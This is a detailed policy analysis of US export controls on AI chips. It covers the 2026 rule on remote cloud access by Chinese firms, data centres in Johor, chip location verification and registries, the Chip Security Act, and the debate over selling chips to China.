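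Exporters can ship to buyers with a US headquarters or parent without BIS's approval if they file monthly reports. According to a separate summary in National Law Review (2026), the reports must name the parties and their ultimate parents, along with the products, their TPP, the quantity and the destination. This gives BIS a record of where the chips went.

The exemption doesn't apply to the end-use control. An American cloud company can import chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it still needs one to rent 758 H100s to ByteDance there. ChinaTalk reports that in early November, before the rule came out, Oracle cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns.

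### How the host governments responded

Malaysia has the most to lose. Data centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion of investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that investors and lenders are reassessing the risks of projects in Johor. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the rule could cut the country's 2027 growth by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, in which data centres face six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of ongoing construction.

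The government has nevertheless promised to cooperate. "We will comply," the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said in an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani plans to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington clarifies the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026). But he wants evidence such as shipping manifests before Malaysia acts against anyone over alleged re-exports, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

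Malaysia doesn't yet have the information it would need to help much. Johari's ministry has no details from operators about their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government plans to make data centres declare the controlled chips they import, but it doesn't expect to bring its data centre bill to parliament until 2027. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some provide only the building and power, and may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

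Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and looking for ways to give local companies "trusted access", according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, the country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, says that investigators looking into the cloud company Megaspeed got very little information from the US server maker Supermicro.

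Malaysia and Singapore have not fought the rule as the Dutch have fought the MATCH Act. They are also in a weaker position, because they need American chips to fill their data centres, whereas the Netherlands has a company that American chipmaking depends on. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system.

### Three sites in Johor

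For now, a government could do most of the work of monitoring data centre customers in one Malaysian state, Johor, which would be far easier than watching every customer in the world. According to ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the tracked compute for Chinese tenants abroad: DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas centres and a Bridge Data Centres site called MY06. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore.

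BIS could therefore achieve a lot by dealing with two operators and their main tenants. WilmerHale explains that, under the rule, BIS can write to individual companies and tell them they need a licence to send specified items to a particular person or destination. BIS wouldn't have to wait for the seller's own checks to find a problem.

This concentration is also recent. The tracked sites in Johor and Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the compute China rents. A trade that grew this quickly in one place could probably grow quickly elsewhere.

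### How much delay the rule might cause

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect in months of delay. If China would reach a given level of compute in March without the rule but in June with it, the delay is three months. The model counts only chips in clusters of more than 2,000. Rented compute is a third of China's supply in those clusters, compared with a fifth overall, because China's domestic chips tend to be in smaller clusters.

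ChinaTalk finds that for every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, the delay by the end of 2028 is slightly more than a month. A simple formula gives a rough check, assuming steady growth:

Delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − share lost))

Stopping a tenth of the rented third removes about 3.3% of China's frontier-usable compute. If that compute would otherwise double every 12 months:

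12 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.967) ≈ 0.6 months

ChinaTalk's figure is nearly twice as high. For the formula to give a full month, China's compute would have to take about 20 months to double, or rental would have to grow to more than half of that compute by 2028. The estimate therefore depends heavily on assumptions about growth. If China's own production grows slowly, China needs longer to replace the chips it can no longer rent, so the rule delays it more.

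The biggest unknown is how much rented compute the rule will actually stop, which explains about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. That depends on how much the rule covers, how many licences BIS approves and how much leaks. Take some invented numbers. If the rule covers 95% of rented compute, BIS approves a fifth of that, and a quarter of what BIS refuses leaks anyway:

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 57% stopped

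At ChinaTalk's rate, this is a delay of a little over six months. But if the rule covers only 60%, and approvals and leakage are each 40%, it stops about 22% and the delay falls to just over two months.

ChinaTalk thinks nearly all the rented frontier compute it can identify falls within the rule's legal scope, but the recommender exemption could change that. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes this company is ByteDance. If BIS accepted that most of the company's chips only recommend videos, much of the compute in Johor could be exempt. McGuire said a broad reading of the exemption would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through."

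ChinaTalk also doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce a rule that other agencies wrote. Controls may delay Chinese AI by less than they delay Chinese compute, because Chinese labs can train on the outputs of American models or steal the models. The labs would still need chips to offer their systems to large numbers of users.

### Whether BIS has the authority

The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces BIS's old position that cloud computing was outside the rules to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill Congress hasn't passed, would extend the Export Control Reform Act to remote access through cloud services. BIS supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for every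 part of the new rule without that legislation.

The drafters tried to avoid the problem by regulating the hardware. BIS can already refuse to let a company export chips for a particular use, so its authority over new sales seems fairly secure. An operator plausibly also "transfers" its chips when it starts renting them to a Chinese company, though this is less certain.

BIS's position looks weakest for data centre operators that installed their chips before November and have kept the same customers. These operators haven't exported anything or changed how they use the chips, and WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition their licence would lift. Under the rule, they risk "future export restrictions". An operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next chips will probably comply without challenging the rule in court, though one that already has all the chips it needs has less reason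 to comply.

BIS also claims some rental was illegal all along. Its October 2023 rule required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says this included chips for a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the compute. BIS advises anyone who broke the rule to report themselves.

The older rule and the new one cover different data centres:

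| H100s at the site | Rented to one Chinese company | Over half of the site's compute? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | Yes | No (9.5 million) |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | No | Yes (633 million) |

BIS's reading has some merit. If a data centre buys chips mainly so that one Chinese company can use them, it has arguably bought them for that company. But BIS's earlier advice and its support for a new law both count against this reading. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

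The claim also creates a problem for operators whose main customer is Chinese. They must apply for a licence by February to keep serving that customer, but the application could be used as evidence that they have been breaking the law since 2023. Some may quietly drop the customer, which would suit BIS. Others may hide the arrangement, which would make it harder to monitor.

### The burden on small providers

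A data centre with fewer than 758 H100s, and no links to other sites, can't exceed the new limit even if all its customers are Chinese. Its supplier may need to check little more than its size. Mid-sized firms with a few thousand chips are harder cases, because they have to investigate who owns their customers but lack the compliance departments that Microsoft or Amazon can afford. They are also responsible for customers who resell compute or train models for other people.

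Sellers may avoid small cloud companies, because a server maker that is unsure about one would rather lose the sale than risk breaking US law. The five-country licences add to this advantage for large American firms. A Malaysian university that wants one H100 server generally needs its supplier to get a licence, while Microsoft can bring in thousands of chips if it files monthly reports. The US government may see this as a benefit, but it gives host governments a reason to look for other suppliers.

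### Where the customers could go next

Chinese companies could still move their rentals to the United States. National Law Review explains that the rule doesn't apply there because chips in an American data centre haven't been exported, and an "in-country" transfer can only happen in a foreign country. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point, but that may not be enough if the rule's basic terms exclude domestic sites.

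US data centres would have plenty of room for Chinese customers. They should have 56 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. Before the rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that China's largest cloud companies would be leasing nearly 4 gigawatts overseas by 2029, according to ChinaTalk. American officials could at least inspect a site in Virginia more easily than one in Johor. But if a Chinese lab is using the chips, their location matters little to a government that wants to keep a lead in compute.

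Rental could also move to other foreign countries. The end-use control would still apply there, but BIS would lose the extra protection of the country licences until the Commerce Secretary added the new host country to the list. The United Arab Emirates is an obvious candidate because it has large data centre ambitions, and BIS presumes approval for most chip exports there and requires no licence when every recipient is on a pre-approved list.

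A Chinese company could instead try to stay under the limit by renting a little compute in many places. Tencent's cancelled lease with Oracle was for 100,000 chips. If they were H100s, Tencent would need 133 sites with 757 chips each to replace them. If it connected those sites to train a single model, they would presumably count as linked data centers, and all of them would be over the limit.

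## The case for tracking every chip

A Chinese company that spread its rentals over 133 small sites would leave BIS with 133 operators to check. Smugglers make it similarly hard to check who owns the chips. Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia. The chips then go to China under new labels, and the shell company disappears. Advocates of chip tracking would attach the control to the chip itself, so that the control still works after several resales. The method most of them favour estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a message.

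### Timing a reply

A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signed number. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number stops anyone from preparing the reply in advance.

Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond. Since the message has to go there and back:

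Maximum distance = 200 × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose BIS has licensed an H200 for a data centre in Johor, and a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply in 3 milliseconds:

200 × 3 ÷ 2 = 300 km

A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds, so the chip can't be there. Even if signing the number added 10 milliseconds to the reply time, the chip could be at most 1,300 kilometres away, well short of China.

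If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, a range that includes both Johor and Shenzhen. The chip may be in China, or the data centre may just have a slow connection. An operator can delay a reply but can't make light travel faster, so a quick reply shows that the chip isn't in China, but a slow one is only a reason to investigate.

Confirming that a chip is outside China is harder near the border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to reply to a local server within 1.4 milliseconds, including the time it takes to sign the reply. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says timed replies are much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls. However, GPS receivers work badly indoors, and their signals can be faked.

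*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) notes that timed replies reveal little during shipping and storage, because a chip that is switched off or packed in a crate can't reply. US authorities have covered part of this gap by secretly putting tracking devices in shipments they consider at high risk of diversion, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) describes, citing Reuters.

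The test also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might be able to extract it. They propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead, and their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Nobody has shown that it works on millions of chips or against a government. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that because no chip can be completely tamper-proof, the goal should be hardware that shows signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. For this to work, someone would eventually have to examine the hardware.

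More fundamentally, a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that would pass the timing test whether it was running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. By ChinaTalk's April estimate, China got more than twice as much compute from rented chips abroad as from smuggled ones, so even perfect tracking would directly affect only the smaller source.

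### Registries and inspections

A landmark server can help detect a misplaced chip only if someone has recorded where the chip is supposed to be. A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and approved location. As a step toward this, CNAS (2025) recommended making companies report exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, arguing that BIS could require this under its existing powers. A registry would also be useful to the Malaysian government, which doesn't know who imports the chips.

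A registry alone contains only what owners report, and a smuggler can report a false address. Timed replies from the chips would test those reports. If 500 chips registered in Johor all stopped replying in the same week, investigators would know which building to visit and who had last claimed to own them. A registry could also help BIS enforce its limit on rented compute, since officials could add up the TPP at each site before asking who the customers were.

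Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five ways to locate chips: visits by inspectors, mail-in inspections, video inspections, software that keeps an inventory, and geolocation, which includes GPS and timed replies. In an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Feldgoise said a good method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and timed replies met all four criteria, and the other methods all fell short on security.

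Security matters because an operator could, for example, stage a video inspection or use AI to generate the footage, as Avellar points out. Avellar suggests using timed replies to screen all chips, then video or a visit when something looks wrong. Independent auditors could make some visits, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

### The cost per chip

IAPS estimated that a timed-reply system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is less than $1 per chip if it covers a million chips. The estimate probably leaves out much of the follow-up work, such as investigating chips that fail to reply.

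The cost of inspecting a chip depends on how many others are in the same building. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the average compensation of a BIS employee at $240,000 a year. If an inspector could make 50 visits a year, which is an invented figure, each visit would cost $4,800 before travel:

| Chips at the site | Staff cost per chip for one visit |
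|---|---|
| 8 | $600 |
| 757 | $6.34 |
| 10,000 | $0.48 |

At a very large site, one inspection may cost less per chip than timed replies, but it only shows where the chips were that day, whereas a server can contact them every hour. As chips spread to smaller sites, inspections become more expensive per chip, while the cost of timed replies hardly changes. The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of them.

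Neither cost is large compared with the price of the chips, which sold for around $37,500 each in an H200 server in 2025. The main constraint on inspections is staff. According to Avellar, BIS had a small budget and outdated technology as of July 2026. He doubts that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would be enough.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act in the defence bill may not require location checks that time a chip's replies. Eastland reports that the final version is set to make the Commerce Department require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Inventory software might therefore be enough, though it is one of the methods that failed the CSET researchers' security test.

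The requirement has loosened since earlier versions. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required every covered chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would instead require reliable verification of whether a chip has been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable". The Congressional Budget Office took this to allow on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. An attestation is a signed promise, much like the one Gigabyte's customer gave before its rack was found in Shanghai.

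In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, points out that the March text lists "periodic" audits as one way to comply, and that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move hardware in or out beforehand. The wording doesn't rule out surprise visits, though, so the department could require them. The March text would give the department up to a year to set the rules, so chips could leave the country without any new safeguard until late 2027.

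The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* defends the flexibility on the grounds that companies could choose what works for their products and would have to tell the department if a chip turned up in the wrong place. That is reasonable for a technology that will change, but it leaves the department to decide whether the law tracks every chip or mostly produces paperwork. The Congressional Budget Office expected BIS to need just ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031, and those employees would also have to write rules, process licence applications and report to Congress. With so few people, BIS would have to rely on companies for most inspections.

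### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia and its trade association long presented tracking as a technical problem. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress that the requirements were untested and might be unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course comply, but never put it in writing. Nvidia hasn't confirmed Foster's account.

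Other evidence suggested that tracking was possible. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google already tracks the AI chips in its own data centres. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, cites working prototypes on H100s. It also complains that the trade associations' demand was a "Catch-22", because they wanted proof that tracking worked worldwide before anyone deployed it worldwide.

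On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neocloud customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) explains that the software collects data such as the chip's power use, temperature, configuration and network delay. Every Nvidia data-centre chip has a digital certificate from the factory, which authenticates the data before the software sends it to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia and BIS can then compare the result with the location on the export licence.

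This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate. But it covers only a small share of chips so far. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement applies to "some" specialised AI clouds and that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. If 100,000 of those were B300s, they would equal about 340,000 H100s, less than 2% of the world total that Epoch AI had counted by April.

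The requirement also targets cloud companies, but many smuggled chips pass through resellers that don't run a cloud. Nvidia says it will check customers' sites after delivery, which should help if the checks include such resellers. Nvidia would still be checking its own sales, though, and as recently as October it dismissed the known diversion of controlled chips as negligible. A law could at least let BIS set the standard and punish a company that ignored a missing chip.

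### Chips that enforce a limit

Neither the Act nor Fleet Intelligence would switch off a smuggled chip. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting. Other proposals would make chips count their own calculations and stop at a limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses limiting how many chips can work together, which would let a buyer run small models but not train a large one.

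These ideas are much less ready than location checks:

| Mechanism | Purpose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | Set a maximum distance from a server | About a year (Avellar) |
| Power monitoring | Detect large amounts of computing at a site | Usable now for rough detection (Ansari) |
| Workload classification | Distinguish AI training from other work | Usable now where operators cooperate (Ansari) |
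| On-chip metering | Count a chip's operations | Needs research and development (Ansari) |
| Enforcement built into the chip | Stop unlicensed or excessive use | Among the least mature (Ansari) |

The extra circuitry would take up little space. One design that Ansari reviews scatters 10,000 security blocks across a chip. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors and can block essential functions if the chip has no valid licence. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and an operator who controls the chip's firmware could interfere with them.

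Security is the harder part. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a separate "guarantee processor" that would sit beside the AI chip and make verifiable claims about its activity. They expect that existing commercial designs won't be secure enough, partly because chipmakers rush products to market and buyers can't easily judge how secure those products are.

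Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering and another four years to deploy it widely. If they started now, the system would be in place between mid-2032 and late 2034. By then, chip production may have spread to countries whose governments won't require metering.

### Back doors and privacy

In late July 2025 the Chinese government summoned Nvidia's representatives over US plans for location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator asked whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denies that they could. The complaint may have been partly tactical,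 since Beijing was also encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips.

American critics have raised a similar objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that compulsory tracking could make chips less secure for everyone who uses them, including US allies. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) adds that passing the Act as part of the defence bill has limited debate.

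The objection is fairly weak against timed replies alone. The chip only has to prove its identity, which modern AI chips can already do, and the server can't give it instructions. The objection is much stronger against operating licences, because whoever issued them could shut down foreign data centres, and so could a hacker who stole the signing keys. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor, with the device locking if their outputs differ. This would protect each side from a back door in the other's processor, but both would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

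Fleet Intelligence raises more serious privacy concerns than a simple timing test. John Villasenor, an engineering and law professor at UCLA, said in Marketplace's *Should the U.S. put location trackers on AI chips?* (2025) that many buyers would rightly be uncomfortable with the surveillance. A timed reply reveals only a chip's identity and a maximum distance. But Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, and Fleet Intelligence collects some of the same kinds of data. To reassure customers, a government could require only the timing data.

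### Chips without the feature

Nvidia planned to launch its location software on Blackwell chips and was still looking for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations, which include the H100 and A100. Even if Nvidia finds a way, customers have to install the software, and someone who has already smuggled a chip has good reason not to. A new law would therefore do little about the hardware already in China. It could make future smuggling more expensive, which Feldgoise expects would deter some smugglers, though he thinks the size of the effect can't be known.

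Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends giving buyers who accept verification easier access to chips. BIS tried a version of this under the AI Diffusion Rule. For one type of approval, buyers had to be able to show that chips hadn't left the approved country, and BIS named timed replies as a possible method. An honest cloud company with older H100s might install the software if doing so helped it buy newer chips.

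Chip tracking also depends on a few US companies designing most of the world's AI chips. Washington can make Nvidia add tracking to millions of chips, but it can't make Huawei do the same. If trackers drove buyers in other countries to Chinese chips, more of the world's compute would be outside any American registry.

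## The case for selling more and controlling less

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks broad controls are self-defeating because they push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. In April 2026 he told a podcaster that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Some officials agree. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, publicly opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act (Esposito and Sergi, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, 2026).

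Among critics who don't sell chips, some doubt that hardware controls can hold back a country with good engineers, and others worry about strained alliances and Chinese retaliation. Many of them want different or steadier controls, not necessarily more sales to China.

### The dependence argument

Programmers write code for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, and a company with years of CUDA code would have to rewrite and retest much of it to move to Huawei's chips. Huang argues that this kind of reliance gives the United States power. Huang, in *‘I take full responsibility’*, his prepared remarks for a meeting with House members on 1 December 2026, wrote that when American technology sets the global standard, Washington has more say over who gets the most advanced technology. The argument has four premises:

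1. Chinese companies that buy US chips will go on buying them, because switching is expensive.
2. Sales to China take revenue from Chinese chipmakers and slow them down.
3. Washington could later cut off the supply, or threaten to.
4. These benefits outweigh the harm China could do with the chips.

The argument needs the first and last premises and at least one of the other two. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared the strategy to that of a drug dealer, who gets customers hooked and then has power over them. He made the comparison in an interview cited in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

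### Willing companies and an unwilling government

Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips and reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026. If the decision to buy were theirs alone, the first premise would look strong.

Beijing has repeatedly overruled them. After Washington began granting licences for the H20 in the summer of 2025, Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2–5 billion of the chips in the next quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, according to Fortune (2025). The Chinese government told companies to stop buying, and a summary of Nvidia's results by VectorShift puts sales at about $50 million. That was at most 2.5% of Nvidia's estimate, and less than 0.1% of the $57 billion in revenue it announced on its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

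Much the same happened with the H200. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that Washington had licensed more buyers but deliveries were still negligible. A month later, James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Beijing had started to let some in. Each company's US licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000, which would be a tenth of that allowance. Beijing seems more willing to let its companies use Nvidia chips abroad than to let data centres at home depend on them.

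*China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a wider policy of this kind. In 2024 officials reportedly told Chinese telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, and Beijing has reportedly planned a cap on imports of advanced AI chips. Asked about a Chinese ban on one of Nvidia's chips in September 2025, Huang acknowledged that the company could serve a market only if the country wanted it to, according to Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*.

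CUDA therefore makes it expensive for a Chinese company to switch, but the Chinese government can decide that the cost is worth paying.

### Revenue for Nvidia or for Huawei

Dossier's *Jensen Huang is a patriot*, an opinion piece in Huang's defence, calls the second premise "revenue denial". When a Chinese company chooses an older Nvidia chip over a domestic one, a Chinese chipmaker loses money it could have spent on better products.

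The best evidence for this comes from the years before the controls. CSIS explains that Beijing pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but they mostly resisted because foreign chips were better. In 2014 and 2015 the government began its most ambitious programme, which has cost an estimated $150 billion. It aimed for Chinese firms to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025, but they reached about 30%. Once US controls made foreign supply unreliable, Chinese companies had their own reason to switch to Chinese chips, and CSIS thinks the controls may achieve what decades of industrial policy could not.

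Supporters of controls are right that China wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022, and they cite the same history to argue that it would pursue this goal whatever the United States sold. But the earlier programme had plenty of money and too few willing customers, and the controls helped persuade Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Selling chips to them again may not reverse this, because they will remember that Washington cut them off and could do it again.

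An Nvidia sale to China takes a sale from Huawei only if Huawei could have supplied the chip instead. Huawei is currently short of high-bandwidth memory, so it can probably sell every AI chip it makes. If so, extra Nvidia sales mostly add to China's total compute, although competition might reduce Huawei's revenue by forcing it to lower its prices.

Even then, Beijing could make up some of the loss. Suppose Nvidia took $10 billion a year in sales from Chinese chipmakers that would have spent a fifth of it on research. They would lose $2 billion a year in research funding. China's $150 billion in state support, spread evenly over 12 years, is $12.5 billion a year, so a 16% increase would replace that funding. Dossier accepts that Beijing will subsidise its chipmakers but argues that making them rely on the state is still better than giving them paying customers. This argument has some merit,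 because customers also find faults in a chip and write software for it, which subsidies can't easily replace.

### How a cut-off would work

A chip keeps working after its maker stops selling to the owner. In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, analyst Chen Jing estimated that existing H20s and H200s could sustain Chinese companies' current operations for another six to 12 months. He expected more trouble when companies needed larger clusters to train their next flagship models. Ending chip sales therefore mostly limits growth, whereas a cloud provider can shut off rented compute at once.

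The November 2026 rule on remote access showed that this kind of dependence gives Washington real power. Tencent's president said reduced access could make a future AI model take longer to develop, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would serve ByteDance. But Washington did not ask Beijing for anything in return, so these effects are weak evidence that a threat could change Chinese policy.

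A threat also loses force once a government has carried it out. According to The Straits Times, the rule is likely to turn home-grown chips from a backup plan into a priority for Chinese companies. A threat also works only if the buyer believes good behaviour will keep the supply open, and Washington's repeated policy changes on the H20, the H200 and rental make that hard to believe. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, told Global Times that the United States "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses".

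If leverage is the aim, renting chips to Chinese companies from American-run data centres makes more sense than exporting them. Nvidia currently takes nearly the opposite position. In a press release on 30 November, it supported legislation to back the new limits on remote access, while Huang kept arguing for sales.

### What the chips would add

Two million H200s would add 2 million H100-equivalents to the 6 million or so that ChinaTalk's November model implies. If China's compute would otherwise double every year, the effect of delivering the whole order would be:

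12 × log₂(8 ÷ 6) ≈ 5 months

China would reach each level of compute about five months sooner, or somewhat less if the H200s replaced chips it would have rented or smuggled. For a government that wants to keep its lead, the sale would make sense only if dependence later set China back by more than that. The compute would arrive within a year, while the benefits of dependence are uncertain and would take much longer to appear.

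The average delay matters less to a government mainly worried about military use. Esposito and Sergi report that Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that H200 sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization". The Korea Times reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in January that China will build its own chip industry anyway and that sales would only give it "a big boost" in the meantime. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so Amodei has a commercial interest too.

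Huang's best reply is that restrictions give Huawei a protected home market, where it can grow large enough to compete abroad. He compares this to the United States losing ground in 5G. But Huawei became a leading maker of telecoms equipment before the United States restricted its supplies, and no large American company was selling competing 5G radio equipment. In AI chips, Nvidia is the leading supplier outside China, and Huawei's output is still too small to export many chips. The comparison will become more worrying if Huawei gets enough memory to make more of them.

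Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, concedes in an interview with The Cipher Brief that a self-sufficient China would increase the risk of strategic surprise. He doesn't think selling chips could prevent this, because nobody could keep China dependent indefinitely. He sees controls as a way to gain time, and their value depends on how the United States and its allies use it.

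### Doing more with fewer chips

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a different case against relying on chip controls. It argues that developers can improve AI with better algorithms as well as more hardware, and that a chip shortage gives them a reason to try. The paper's main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model for far less than its US competitors had spent. The paper also argues that countries benefit from AI by putting it to use quickly, often with smaller models that don't need the best chips.

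DeepSeek is a slightly awkward example, because it trained on H800s, which were legal to buy at the time. Better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to train a model. A Chinese lab with 10,000 chips can now do what used to take 20,000, but an American lab with 100,000 can do what used to take 200,000, so the American lab still has ten times as much effective compute.

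Even so, the Chinese lab can now do things it couldn't do before. James Sanders, of the Center for a New American Security, told The Cipher Brief that the best models need ever more compute, while any given level of ability needs less over time. Chip controls may therefore preserve a lead for years but only delay China in building a model with a particular dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software.

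Chatham House would add other layers of control, including compute thresholds, checks on cloud customers, and limits on who can use a finished model and how much they can use it. It doesn't conclude that the United States should sell more chips.

### Allies and rare earths

Chatham House also thinks Washington's policy changes have made it harder for allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. Esposito and Sergi add that each reversal makes the United States look like a less reliable supplier. In February 2026, for instance, the administration withdrew a draft rule on worldwide chip sales within weeks of sending it for review. The Dutch response to the MATCH Act shows that strict controls can anger allies, but lenient controls can also anger them if the rules keep changing.

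China can retaliate by restricting exports of the materials it supplies. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets for cars, weapons and chipmaking machines. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three other metals with electronic and military uses. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, in response to new US tariffs. When H20 sales resumed that summer, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal covering Chinese magnets.

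The Affiliates Rule, BIS's attempt to cover subsidiaries of listed companies, provoked a stronger response. Ten days after BIS issued it on 29 September 2025, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. They would have required a Chinese licence even for some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material, much like the US foreign direct product rule. By early November, China's retaliation had made Washington suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, under a truce in which China suspended its new controls for the same period.

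Chip controls weren't the only cause, since the two countries were also fighting over tariffs. Supporters of controls could also argue that giving way encourages Beijing to threaten again. Still, a government planning a new control should weigh the likely response against the control's benefits, especially while it has no source of rare earths outside China.

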